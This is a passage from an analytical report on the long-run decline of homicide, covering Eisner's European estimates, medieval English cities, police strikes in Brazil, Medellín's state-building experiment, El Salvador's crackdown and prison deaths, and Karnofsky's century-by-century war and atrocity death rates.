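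### Which regions became safer first

Eisner collected about 390 estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics existed. His averages for western Europe are 32 homicides per 100,000 people per year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The table gives his regional averages, with brackets around those based on fewer than five estimates.

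| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | (3) | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | (8) | 9 |
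| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Murder fell first in England and the Low Countries (now the Netherlands and Belgium). England's murder rate was already down to 7 in the sixteenth century, but almost no usable records survive from about 1350 to 1559, so nobody knows when the fall began. Amsterdam's rate roughly halved during the sixteenth century, from about 40 to 20.

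Murder rates in Scandinavia began to fall later but fell faster. Around 1600, Stockholm and two smaller towns in the Swedish kingdom still had rates of 30 to 60. The fall began in about 1620, and by 1754 Sweden's national rate was 1.3. Italy's rate was the last to fall, mostly after the middle of the nineteenth century. Even in the early 1880s, the district of Palermo had a rate of 45.1, compared with 3.6 in the district of Milan.

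The German and Swiss figures are the hardest to interpret. Their apparent drop in the fifteenth century probably reflects a change of source, from lists of banished suspects (many of whom had fled) to records of trials.

Most of the fall in murder came from fewer fights between men. Before 1600, the overall homicide rate was about 30 per 100,000 people a year, and about 7% of victims were women. In the eighteenth century, the rate was about 3, and 27% of victims were women. Killings of men therefore fell by about 92%, and killings of women by about 61%. Medieval officials may have missed many killings inside the home, so the true difference may be smaller or larger.

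### London, York and Oxford

Comparing places under the same ruler can help separate the effect of law enforcement from other changes over the centuries. Eisner, Brown and colleagues mapped 355 killings from fourteenth-century coroners' inquests in London, York and Oxford in *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities* (2025). London and York had 20 to 30 homicides per 100,000 people per year, and Oxford had 90 to 100, as *Broken Skulls and the State!* reports. Arrests were most common in London and rarest in Oxford. Overall, only 23% of homicides led to an arrest, according to Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025).

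Oxford's rate comes from five or six killings a year among about 6,000 people, so one more or one fewer killing a year would change it by about 17 per 100,000. The same team had earlier estimated a rate of 60 to 75, using a population of 7,000. The smaller population explains less than half of the increase. Oxford was probably much more violent than the other two cities, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

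Students were the main reason Oxford had a higher homicide rate than London or York. The University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* reports that, among Oxford killers whose background is known, coroners described 75% as clerics, along with 72% of the victims. In Oxford, "cleric" usually meant a student or another member of the university. The ordinary courts couldn't prosecute clerics, and church courts usually gave them a penance or a fine. Killings of everyone else came to about 25 to 28 per 100,000 of the city's population, close to the total rate for London or York.

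This fits the Leviathan hypothesis, because the people whom the king's courts could not punish did most of the killing. But students were also young, male, armed and far from home. Brown and Eisner, in *Our medieval murder maps reveal the surprising geography of violence*, describe rival student factions based on home region. They might have been violent under any law. York also made fewer arrests than London without having a clearly higher homicide rate. The contrast among the three cities therefore has several possible explanations. Following students before and after they lost their legal protection would be a better test.

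London and York pose another problem for the hypothesis. England was unified early, and its kings had claimed the sole right to try homicides since the Norman period. Yet two of its most important cities had homicide rates about twenty times those of modern western Europe.

### Did stronger states cause the fall?

The best evidence that states reduced murder comes from changes in how courts treated killers. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled the killing an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine to the victim's family and went on living respectably. Between 1480 and 1530, Zurich's authorities fought over this defence and largely abandoned it. Across continental Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges took over cases that families had settled by payment or revenge,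 and began to treat killing as a capital crime. Homicide was falling in much of northern Europe at the same time.

Centralisation matches the timing much less well. The Low Countries were among the first regions to become safer, but they were an association of largely independent cities and provinces. England had few soldiers and a small bureaucracy. Italian cities had large police forces, with one officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, but they stayed violent for centuries longer.

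The state may have done more to reduce murder in Sweden than Eisner's account suggests. He cites two historians who found no increase in state intervention that could explain the fall in murder in Swedish towns after about 1630. But Schwerhoff and his colleagues report that the Swedish crown set up courts of appeal in Stockholm in 1614, Turku in 1623 and Jönköping in 1634. These courts supervised local judges and reviewed every death sentence. The timing is close enough that better courts could have contributed to the fall, though Sweden was also fighting major wars and its church was preaching harder against sin.

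Finland belonged to the same kingdom as Sweden and shared its laws, but homicide apparently rose in Finland from about 1750 while it fell in Sweden. Gangs of young men with knives terrorised part of western Finland for about a century. Homicide also rose across most of western Europe between the 1950s and the early 1990s, when governments had far more police, money and information than any early modern king.

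The historian Peter Blastenbrei, who studied Rome, thinks north and south differed because people in the north increasingly accepted the state as legitimate, while a deep rift divided people in the south from the authorities. A large police force is of limited use when witnesses won't talk to it and victims' families would rather take revenge themselves. This could explain why Italian cities stayed violent, but it is hard to test without independent evidence of what ordinary Romans thought.

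### Self-restraint, religion, trade and medicine

If Elias was right about self-restraint, courtiers should have given up violence before the people who copied them. The evidence partly supports this. Medieval elites were at least as violent as other people. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, nobles made up about 4% of the population and 18% of recorded violent offenders, but only 4% of murderers. In Amsterdam after 1620, wealthy citizens gave up violence while poorer men kept fighting with knives. In Sardinia, where homicide was still very common in the late eighteenth century, nobles killed at about the same rate as everyone else.

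But Amsterdam's elite were merchants in a republic, so they can't have learned restraint by competing for favour at a king's court. Their behaviour fits Elias's argument about trade better than his argument about courtiers. The evidence on class is also limited to a handful of local studies, and richer killers may have found it easier to stay out of the records.

Trade alone is also a weak explanation for the fall in murder, because Venice and Florence were among Europe's great commercial cities and had many homicides. The evidence for literacy is also weak. Around 1900, homicide was highest in regions where few people could read, but those regions were also poorer, more rural and further from the main centres of government, and nobody has separated these influences.

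Religion may have helped reduce homicide, though Protestantism alone doesn't explain the fall. Protestant preachers urged people to examine their consciences and live soberly, and several of the regions where homicide fell early were Protestant. But the Catholic Church ran its own campaigns for moral discipline, and in mostly Catholic Brussels the homicide rate fell from about 20 in the fifteenth century to 10 in the sixteenth and 4 or 5 in the seventeenth. Religious belief also led some people to kill. In early eighteenth-century Stockholm, women made up over 40% of those who committed homicide, a far higher share than usual. Some suicidal women feared that killing themselves would send them to hell, so they killed someone else, usually their own child, in order to be executed.

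Another sociologist, Émile Durkheim, thought that violence declined as individuals broke free of their duties to the group. A man who no longer has to avenge insults to his family has one less reason to kill. This fits the decline in fights over honour, but it may restate the change more than explain it. People could have stopped taking revenge because they cared less about family honour, or they could have come to care less about it because courts now dealt with killers.

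Better wound care explains very little of the fall before the late nineteenth century, because doctors could do little for a serious wound until then. It matters more for comparisons with the present. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, a quarter of homicide victims died immediately. If the same share did in medieval Europe, and modern medicine could have saved everyone else, Eisner's medieval average would fall from 32 to 8, still nearly six times his twentieth-century average.

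Eisner favours broad cultural change as the explanation. In *Modernity Strikes Back*, he argues that ideals of how to live spread through institutions and shaped both the long fall in violence and its rise after 1960. An advantage of this explanation is that it covers the rise as well as the fall. However, researchers have mostly chosen their explanations after seeing the trend, so almost any large change between 1500 and 1900 could look like a cause.

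### Trust in government

The historian Randolph Roth argues that people kill less when they trust their government and each other. Ohio State University's *Homicide rates linked to trust in government, sense of belonging, study suggests* lists four beliefs that he found alongside low homicide rates in the United States and western Europe over four centuries. People believed that their government was stable and its courts fair and effective, that its officials had a right to rule, that they shared a bond with their fellow citizens, and that they could win respect without violence.

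Roth's best early example is colonial New England. Before 1637, the homicide rate among European colonists was over 100 per 100,000 adults. It was about seven to nine for the next four decades, fell again at the start of the eighteenth century, and was about one by the century's end. The sudden decline coincided with a growing sense of Protestant and racial solidarity, as the colonists united against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king, James II. Roth found that it did not coincide with stronger courts, better policing or a better economy.

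Roth (2011) reports the same link between trust and low homicide in dozens of countries since at least the seventeenth century. He suggests that people who see their government as hostile feel dishonoured and become quicker to attack both friends and strangers. The American homicide rate rose by 60% between 2014 and 2021, according to Ohio State University's *How America's elites may hold the key to lowering murder rates*. The American state did not weaken to the same degree. The pandemic cannot explain the whole rise either, because homicides began rising in 2015 (Roth 2024, *Government Legitimacy, Social Solidarity, and American Homicide in Historical Perspective*).

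The main difficulty is that murder also destroys trust in government, because people who see killers go free have good reason to doubt it. Low trust could therefore be either a cause or a result of murder. Nobody surveyed public opinion in the seventeenth century, and historians who infer it from political events usually already know whether homicide was rising or falling.

Roth's first belief, that courts are effective, also depends partly on the strength of the state, since people are unlikely to keep believing it if the courts never catch anyone. Trust and enforcement probably depend on each other. In the Pacifist's Dilemma, a moderate fine keeps the peace only among neighbours who expect each other to keep it. The European record fits this combination better than it fits force alone, because Italy's cities were heavily policed but were not among the safest in Europe.

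### Deaths outside the series

Homicide rates leave out people whom governments killed lawfully. Suppose a county of 100,000 people reduces its homicides from 20 a year to 7 by hanging an extra 13 people a year. Eisner's method would show a fall of almost two-thirds, although just as many people would be dying by violence. Nobody has shown that executions cancelled out the fall in homicide, but the omission matters most in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when courts were hanging more killers.

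The series also leaves out deaths in war. Eisner's average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland in the first half of the seventeenth century is 11 per 100,000, the same as in the century before, even though the Thirty Years' War was fought entirely in those years. For the break-even condition, this means the series measures the private killings that a ruler may have prevented but not the deaths he caused.

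It also excludes people Europeans killed overseas. In 1621, just as Amsterdam's wealthy citizens were giving up violence at home, the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. The company was based in Amsterdam, and the Dutch state had given it the power to wage war. Roth's New England homicide rates count only European colonists. He dates the start of their first great fall to 1637, the year English colonists and their Native American allies killed several hundred Pequot people in a single attack on a village at Mystic, Connecticut.

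## Police strikes, crackdowns and field experiments

Homicide in Europe fell over several centuries in which courts, trade, religion and manners all changed, so historians struggle to isolate what the state contributed. A police strike changes only policing, and does so within hours. If killings jump when officers stop work and drop when they return, slow changes in trade or manners can't be the reason.

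Sudden changes also avoid the problem that the number of police depends on crime. Governments send more officers to places where killings are rising, and more officers record more crimes, so a simple comparison can make it look as if police cause violence. A strike over pay avoids this, as long as its timing is unrelated to the murder rate.

But a strike tests only a small part of the Leviathan hypothesis. It takes some officers off the streets for a week or two, while the courts, prisons and army remain, and killers know they may still be caught later. It therefore shows the effect of having fewer police in a working state, not the effect of having no state. It is also too short for people to adapt. Over several years without police, neighbours might organise patrols, one gang might defeat the others and impose order, or revenge killings might grow into feuds, so the long-run effect could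 be smaller or larger than in the first fortnight.

### Ceará with half its police

In the Brazilian state of Ceará, which has nearly 9 million people, the police who patrol the streets stopped work on 19 February 2020 after rejecting a pay offer. Their associations said about 65% of them joined the strike. Brazil's president sent up to 2,500 soldiers to replace them. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, estimates that the number of police and soldiers on the streets still fell by about half.

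Ceará had 72 homicides in the week before the strike, 201 in the strike's first week, 137 in its second, and 72 in the week after the police returned.

Aziani estimated how many people would have been killed without the strike by fitting a forecasting model to five years of weekly homicide counts. The model predicted 68 deaths for the first week and 65 for the second, so the actual numbers were 197% and 110% higher. A second model put the increases at 252% and 144%. Chance is a very poor explanation, since under the first model, counts so far from the predictions had less than a 1% probability.

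Something other than the strike may have contributed. In Alagoas, another violent state in the same region, the police kept working, but homicides still rose from about 23 a week to about 37 during the same fortnight, possibly because it included Carnival. Aziani allowed for this by comparing the two states, and reported that the strike increased homicides by 76% to 105%. Those figures are logarithmic coefficients misread as percentages. The correct conversion gives 114% to 184%, which agrees well with the forecasts, so the strike probably at least doubled the number of killings.

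The comparison with Alagoas also suggests that killings in Ceará stayed about 28% to 54% above the expected level for four weeks after the strike, perhaps because of revenge. But in the forecasting models, any difference in those weeks could be due to chance.

During the strike, Ceará's homicide rate was equivalent to about 98 per 100,000 people per year, compared with about 38 in the forecast. That rate is a little below Thomson and Halstead's median of 124 for foragers and far below their 595 for stateless farmers. Modern hospitals and the half of the police force still on duty both account for some of the difference.

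### Why the Brazilian estimates differ

Other studies of Brazilian police strikes found much smaller effects. Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, examined 3,597 municipalities between 2010 and 2014 and found that strikes raised the homicide rate by 16% on average. Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, used daily death records from every state between 2000 and 2019, when the street police went on strike 29 times, and found 45% more homicides on strike days.

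| Study | Strikes | Period measured | Rise in homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziani | Ceará, 2020 | Each week of the strike | 110–252% |
| Mancha | 29 strikes, 2000–2019 | Strike days only | 45% |
| Cardoso and Resende | 13 strikes, 2010–2014 | Whole months | 16% |

Most of the gap between 45% and 16% comes from the period measured. The average strike lasted about eight and a half days, so a monthly total also includes about three weeks of normal policing. If homicides rise by 45% for 8.5 days out of 30, the monthly total rises by

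45% × 8.5/30 ≈ 13%

which is close to Cardoso and Resende's 16%. Neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval around Mancha's estimate runs from about 14% to 77%.

Ceará's 2020 police strike was much deadlier than the average police strike, so its results aren't representative of Brazil as a whole. It happened during a gang war. The state's police had also gone on strike around New Year 2012, when a single gang dominated the state's drug trade, and Mancha found that killings rose less during that strike.

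Mancha's checks make it more likely that the absence of police caused the extra deaths. Homicides were no higher than usual in the month before a strike, and traffic deaths of pedestrians and cyclists did not clearly rise during one. The 194 strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes but seldom patrol, had little or no effect on homicides. In the short run, safety seems to depend on having officers on the street who might interrupt an attack.

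### Gangs and everyone else

For the 2020 strike, Mancha checked the victims' names against court records. In Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, a gang founded in 2016 was fighting an older one for control of drug routes to the port. During the strike, homicides rose much more in the four districts where the gangs were competing than in the other nine. Victims with criminal records accounted for about 69% of the increase in those four districts.

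Mancha explains this with a model that closely resembles Hobbes's argument about distrust. Suppose two gangs share a territory worth 100, so that each has 50. A gang that attacks first has a 70% chance of taking all of it, the fighting costs 10, and police intervention would cost another 40. If the police have a 50% chance of intervening, an attack is worth

70 − 10 − 20 = 40

which is less than the 50 the gang already has. If a strike cuts the chance of intervention to 10%, an attack is worth 70 − 10 − 4 = 56, and attacking pays. The other gang has the same incentive, and neither can trust the other to wait.

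The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but limited. It comes from thirteen days in one city, and Mancha identified the contested districts by where killings of suspected criminals had already risen. A criminal record also doesn't prove that someone belonged to a gang. Depending on the offences counted, 43% to 53% of all the homicide victims Mancha could identify between 2014 and 2020 had such a record, so 69% is less unusual than it first appears.

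Across all 29 strikes, nearly all the extra victims were men, and most died from gunshots. The rises in killings of women and killings at home were too small to distinguish from chance. These results bear on the disagreement between Hobbes and Elias about why people keep the peace. Armed rivals attacked within days of the police leaving, as Hobbes would expect, but there is no clear sign that husbands and neighbours did the same. Elias's theory of self-restraint may describe most people well even in a very violent country, while a minority may refrain from killing mainly because the police are nearby.

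A strike could also save some people whom police would otherwise kill. Brazilian police kill often. In São Paulo in 2012, they killed an average of 1.6 people a day, according to research that Aziani quotes. Mancha found that the number of deaths attributed to police action in health records did not change measurably during strikes, so any lives saved this way were too few to offset the rise in other killings.

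These results may not apply to safer countries. Aziani mentions a study of police strikes in eleven American cities in the 1960s and 1970s that found no effect on theft. The study didn't focus on murder, but it suggests that the consequences of a strike depend on who is ready to take advantage of the police's absence.

### More state without more police in Medellín

Police strikes reduce the state's presence. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Medellín, Colombia, that increased it, using civilian officials instead of police. The researchers designed the experiment with the city government in 80 neighbourhoods of 1,000 to 3,000 people each. They chose 40 at random to receive much more attention from the city for 20 months, starting in April 2018. Random choice gives better evidence than a strike, because when and where a strike happens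 may be related to violence.

Almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood in Medellín has a *combo*, a gang with a local monopoly on drug sales and other illegal business. Many combos also charge residents for protection, settle disputes and chase debts. In a citywide survey, residents of 31% of these neighbourhoods rated the combo as more responsive than the state to disputes and disorder.

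Each of the 40 chosen neighbourhoods got its own full-time city official, whereas one official normally covers about 540 blocks. The official organised meetings, referred family and neighbour disputes to the right agency, and passed complaints to a special task force. These neighbourhoods received at least ten times the usual attention from the city.

On average, residents barely noticed. They didn't trust the government more or think it handled disputes better, and the combos were as active and as well regarded as before.

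The average combines very different results across neighbourhoods. In the half where the state had been relatively strong to begin with, residents' opinion of the state rose by about 10%, reported crime fell by about 40%, and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 45%. In the half where the combo had been stronger, nothing improved, and opinions of the state may have worsened slightly.

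Blattman and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they assumed extra help would matter most where the state had done least. The most likely reason for their result is that the city didn't deliver the promised help. Officials in the weaker neighbourhoods reported broken promises about twice as often. One of them gathered more than 60 residents for a meeting with the city, and nobody from the city came. The combos rarely interfered, so they probably weren't the reason.

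Blattman and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. A government may need some minimum presence in a place before it can get anything done there, or the weaker neighbourhoods may have been less organised and so less able to make officials keep their word. The second resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's view that organised citizens make a state more capable.

The difference between the two halves is less certain than the weak average result. Blattman and colleagues had planned the comparison in advance, but each half had only 40 neighbourhoods, and the difference disappeared when they measured the state's initial strength by how visible police and city staff were. They call for caution and more experiments.

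The experiment provides very little evidence about killing. Recorded homicides rose in the neighbourhoods that received extra attention, but the numbers were small. Forty neighbourhoods of this size have between 40,000 and 120,000 residents, so a rate of 25 per 100,000 would mean only 10 to 30 homicides a year. The programme also didn't change anyone's chance of punishment for murder. Gang members told the researchers that they worried about the police but didn't see civilian officials as a threat. The experiment is better evidence that state capacity, which some accounts of the Leviathan hypothesis take for granted, is hard to build. A rich and well-run city spent 20 months trying to build it and made progress only where it already had some presence.

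### El Salvador before the state of exception

El Salvador's government relied on force, and on a far larger scale. For decades two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, had controlled many neighbourhoods, extorted residents and fought the police. Both grew out of groups of young men the United States had deported in the 1990s. In Weber's terms, the state had lost its monopoly on force in much of its territory.

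El Salvador had 6,656 homicides in 2015, or 106.3 per 100,000 people, according to a BBC report summarised in *From World's Most Dangerous Nation to Safest in the Americas* (Delgado, 2026). Ceará reached roughly the same rate during its police strike, but El Salvador's lasted all year.

The homicide rate then fell steeply for several years. Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy*, report that it had fallen to about 1.5 per 100,000 a month (about 18 a year) by 2019 and stayed near that level in 2020 and 2021. The rate had therefore already dropped by 83% before the country's mass arrests.

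Nobody has fully explained this earlier fall. President Nayib Bukele took office in June 2019 and sent police and soldiers into the most violent areas, but the decline had begun under his predecessor. In 2021 the US Treasury accused his government of paying the gangs to keep killings down, which he denied. If the accusation is true, the gangs still decided how many people were killed, and the low rate was a poor measure of the state's strength.

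In March 2022, El Salvador had 87 murders in three days, 62 of them on a single day. The authorities blamed MS-13. On 27 March the legislature declared a state of exception, which suspended freedom of assembly and association and let the security forces arrest people without a warrant. Three days later, it raised prison sentences for ordinary gang members from 3–5 years to 20–30, and for gang leaders from 6–9 years to 40–45. By December the number of prisoners had risen from 40,000 to 100,000.

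El Salvador's official homicide rate fell from 1.9 per 100,000 people in 2024 to 1.3 in 2025, based on 82 killings. Police reported no homicides on 182 of the first 211 days of 2026, according to Diario La Página's *El Salvador suma 182 días sin homicidios* (2026).

Most of the lives saved since 2015 were saved before the state of exception, because the rate fell by 88 points between 2015 and 2021 and by about 17 points between 2021 and 2025. The later fall was proportionally larger, though, at 93%, and took the country from a rate that was still high by world standards to one of the lowest in the Americas.

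### Can we trust the official count?

The homicide figures are still in dispute (Prensa Libre, *¿El país más seguro del mundo?*, 2026). Critics object that the official count leaves out suspected gang members whom police and soldiers kill in reported shoot-outs, bodies found in hidden graves, and deaths in prison. These omissions are serious for this report's question because two of the three involve people who were killed by state forces or died in state custody.

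The omissions are very unlikely to account for the whole fall. El Salvador has about 6.3 million people, so the 2021 rate of 18 per 100,000 would mean about 1,130 killings a year. The government recorded 82 in 2025, so it would have had to leave out more than 1,000 for the true rate to match 2021's. If the true number were three times the official one, the rate would be about 4, less than a quarter of the 2021 rate.

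### How much did the crackdown achieve?

Santos and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the crackdown by building a "synthetic" El Salvador, a weighted average of similar countries. They chose the weights so that the average matched El Salvador's homicide rate and economy from mid-2019 to early 2022. The weights were 74% for Guatemala, 16% for Honduras and 10% for Mexico.

Before the crackdown, the real and synthetic countries both had roughly 4.5 to 7 homicides per 100,000 people each quarter. In the second quarter of 2022, the real rate dropped to 1.0 while the synthetic rate stayed at 5.0, making the real rate 80% lower. A year later, it was 89% lower. The rate had been flat for about two years before the crackdown, so an older decline does not explain the sudden drop well.

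The main weakness of this method is the small number of countries. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Santos and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of six neighbouring countries as if it had carried out the crackdown. None showed a change nearly as large as El Salvador's. But with only seven countries, El Salvador would have a one in seven chance (14%) of showing the largest change even if the crackdown had no effect, and the test can't give stronger evidence than that.

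They also compared El Salvador's 14 departments with the 18 departments of Honduras. Their main result is a fall of 48%, but they again treat a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. The same comparison using ordinary rates gives a fall of 55%. This figure is lower than the synthetic estimate partly because the comparison covers only 2022 and appears to count March, when 87 people were killed in three days, as part of the crackdown.

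The arrests themselves may explain less of the fall than Santos and colleagues suggest. They found that a 1% rise in a department's monthly detention rate went with a 0.15% fall in homicides, and multiplied this by a 150% increase to get a fall of 23%, about half of their 48%. This shortcut works only for small changes. A quantity that grows by 150% becomes 2.5 times as large, and

2.5^−0.15 ≈ 0.87

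which is a fall of only 13%. The 150% also matches the growth in the number of prisoners, while the 0.15% refers to monthly arrests. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish that the arrests caused the fall. Fear of arrest, soldiers on the streets and the collapse of the gangs' organisation may have mattered as much as locking up particular killers.

In household surveys, street robbery fell by 29% after the crackdown, but assault, car theft and other theft did not measurably change. This pattern is more consistent with the crackdown breaking up gangs that controlled the streets than with harsh punishment making Salvadorans more law-abiding in general.

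El Salvador is strong evidence for Hobbes's narrower point that a state can reduce murder very quickly by taking back its monopoly on force from armed groups. The reduction there has now lasted more than four years.

### Deaths in custody

El Salvador's government has arrested more than 93,000 people under the state of exception, about one in every 68 residents. Prosecutors admit that almost 90% of them are in prison without a trial, according to an AFP report in CR Hoy, *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026).

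Two human rights groups count prisoner deaths. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, which gives legal aid to detainees, had counted at least 588 in 56 months by November 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *SJH denuncia 588 muertes en centros penales* (2026). Cristosal had documented at least 454 by late October and found signs of violence in 87 of them. The table compares yearly averages of these counts with official homicides.

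| | Deaths per year | Per 100,000 residents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official homicides, 2021 | about 1,130 | 18 |
| Official homicides, 2025 | 82 | 1.3 |
| All deaths in custody (Socorro Jurídico Humanitario) | 126 | 2.0 |
| Deaths in custody with signs of violence (Cristosal) | 19 | 0.3 |

On these figures, more people die in custody under the state of exception in an average year than the government recorded as homicide victims in 2025. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 126 includes deaths from illness. Among 93,000 people, some would have died of illness within five years wherever they were, but some of the sick probably died because of how the prisons treated them. The director of Socorro Jurídico Humanitario told AFP that guards beat new prisoners on arrival and that prisons deny people medical treatment, food and water. Famines caused by policy raise the same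 question of whether to count such deaths as violent. The 0.3 is a low estimate of violent deaths in custody and the 2.0 is a high one, unless the groups have missed many deaths. No government representative came to the October hearing of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to give an official version.

An average over all residents also hides how unequally people share the risk. Among the 93,000 people arrested, deaths with signs of violence come to about 20 per 100,000 per year. This is about fifteen times the official national homicide rate, and slightly above the rate that all Salvadorans faced in 2021. The true rate in prison is higher, because many of the 93,000 were there for only part of the period.

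Cristosal says 78% of the dead had no links to gangs, and Socorro Jurídico Humanitario says 94% had no criminal profile. Few detainees have had a trial, so courts have tested few of these cases. Bukele recently announced a plan to release early about 5,000 people he describes as guilty of minor crimes. The Commission's rapporteur for El Salvador warned that innocent prisoners may plead guilty to get out.

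Even if we count every recorded death in custody as a killing by the state, the crackdown has probably saved many more lives than it has taken so far. A fall from 18 to 1.3 homicides per 100,000 prevents about 17 deaths per 100,000 a year. Subtracting the 2.0 deaths in custody leaves about 15, or more than 900 people a year. This assumes that the homicide rate would otherwise have stayed at 18, as the synthetic comparison suggests. Under the break-even condition, the government would cancel that gain if it killed 1% of the population about once every 68 years.

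We can't tell how likely that is from four and a half years of data. The same government has replaced the judges of the constitutional court and abolished presidential term limits, so it now faces few of the executive constraints that might stop it from using its new powers more widely.

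## Adding up wars and atrocities over 2,500 years

The worst wars and atrocities may be centuries apart, so estimating their average cost means adding them up over a very long period.

Pinker listed the 21 worst things people have done to each other, with death tolls adjusted for world population. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, objects in its blog post *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* that the list mixes episodes of very different lengths. The Second World War lasted seven years, and the slave trade in the Middle East about 1,200. The list shows that some earlier episodes were as deadly as the Second World War, but it doesn't show that any earlier century was as deadly as the twentieth.

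### A death rate for each century

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that post and the later Cold Takes essay, calculated a death rate for every century since the fifth BCE. He took his death tolls from Matthew White's book *Atrocities*, which ranks the hundred deadliest episodes in history. He spread each toll evenly over the years the episode lasted, added up the deaths in each century, and divided by 100 years and by the world's median population in that century. For example, White's toll of 66 million for the Second World War, divided by 100 years and about 2.5 billion people, gives 26 deaths per 100,000 per year, roughly a third of the twentieth century's total rate.

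| Century | Deaths per 100,000 per year | Deadliest episode | Its share of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th BCE | 3 | Warring States period in China | 60% |
| 1st CE | 35 | Xin dynasty in China | 94% |
| 8th | 38 | An Lushan rebellion in China | 90% |
| 10th | 4 | Middle Eastern slave trade | 94% |
| 13th | 98 | Genghis Khan | 90% |
| 14th | 55 | Timur | 56% |
| 15th | 21 | Timur | 29% |
| 16th | 30 | Atlantic slave trade | 30% |
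| 17th | 105 | Fall of the Ming dynasty in China | 48% |
| 18th | 33 | Famines in British India | 34% |
| 19th | 45 | Taiping rebellion in China | 36% |
| 20th | 81 | Second World War | 33% |

Deaths from wars and atrocities averaged about 10 per 100,000 people per year over the seventeen centuries before 1200 and about 58 over the eight centuries since. There is no clear trend within those eight centuries. A reader suggested that the result might depend on where each century starts, so Karnofsky recalculated the rate for every 100-year window from 1500 onwards and found much the same pattern.

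Karnofsky then added a guess for murder, assuming 100 murders per 100,000 people per year everywhere before the thirteenth century. After that, he based Europe's rate on court records and assumed that the rate elsewhere fell from the early nineteenth century. On these assumptions, the total shows no clear fall between 500 BCE and the Industrial Revolution, or even later. He concludes on Cold Takes that larger wars and atrocities may have cancelled most or all of the fall in murder until the middle of the twentieth century. In the earlier post, he had thought they probably cancelled only part of it.

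This conclusion depends heavily on the guess of 100. With it, the centuries before 1200 average about 110 violent deaths per 100,000 per year. Adding Thomson and Halstead's allowance of 15 for murder to the twentieth century's 81 gives 96, so the risk fell slightly. But if we replace the 100 with Eisner's medieval European average of 32, the early centuries average 42, and the risk more than doubled. Karnofsky bases a high guess partly on medieval Oxford, where students did most of the killing, and on the early American colonies. Neither is much evidence about murder in ancient India or China, so we don't know whether the total rose or fell before 1950.

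Karnofsky also found it striking that huge atrocities became more common at about the time Europe's murder rate began to fall, as if violence had moved from individuals to states. However, the Mongols account for almost all of the thirteenth-century jump, and most of their victims lived in Asia, far from the English and Dutch towns where murder was about to decline. The timing is therefore weak evidence that governments became more dangerous as they suppressed private violence.

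### Why 81 is higher than 75

Karnofsky's figure of 81 for the twentieth century is higher than Thomson and Halstead's 75, even though theirs includes murder and his doesn't. Without murder, their figure is Pinker's 60, which is 21 lower than Karnofsky's.

Famine doesn't explain it, because both numbers include famines caused by policy. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Karnofsky wrote that he and Pinker had both let White decide which famines to count.

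More than half of the gap between Pinker's rate of 60 and Karnofsky's rate of 81 comes from the population figures they used. Pinker's rate and his total of 180 million deaths imply an average population of 3 billion. Karnofsky used the median, about 2.5 billion, which is lower because the population grew so fast after 1950. Dividing Pinker's death toll by 2.5 billion gives a rate of 72. The other 9 points come from Karnofsky's higher implied death toll of about 200 million. His smaller population is probably the better choice for measuring risk, because most of the victims died in the first half of the century.

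### How fragile the totals are

In 755 An Lushan, a general of China's Tang dynasty, rebelled against the emperor. Censuses after the rebellion recorded about two-thirds fewer people than before it, a fall of 36 million, and Pinker used that number as the death toll. White later argued that the weakened government had probably failed to find many surviving taxpayers. He put the real fall at perhaps 26 million, and halved that to 13 million to be cautious.

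The eighth century's rate is 38 with 13 million deaths. With 36 million, it would be about 97, the same as in the century of Genghis Khan. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, list a low estimate of 8 million, which would make the rate about 25, and say that even 13 million could be ten times too high.

The Mongol toll is just as uncertain. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan. Cold Takes cites an estimate of 11 to 15 million, which would cut the thirteenth century's rate from 98 to between 34 and 43. Rummel's estimate of 4 million would cut it to 19. Half of the seventeenth century's deaths come from census records of the fall of the Ming, and halving the Ming estimate would lower that century's rate to 80. Together, these two plausible corrections would make the twentieth century the deadliest on record.

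The estimates differ most for the Three Kingdoms, a period of civil war in third-century China. The wars killed about 1.3% of the world's population in Karnofsky's table, but 19% according to Cirillo and Taleb. The higher figure would give the third century a rate of about 190, by far the worst in the table.

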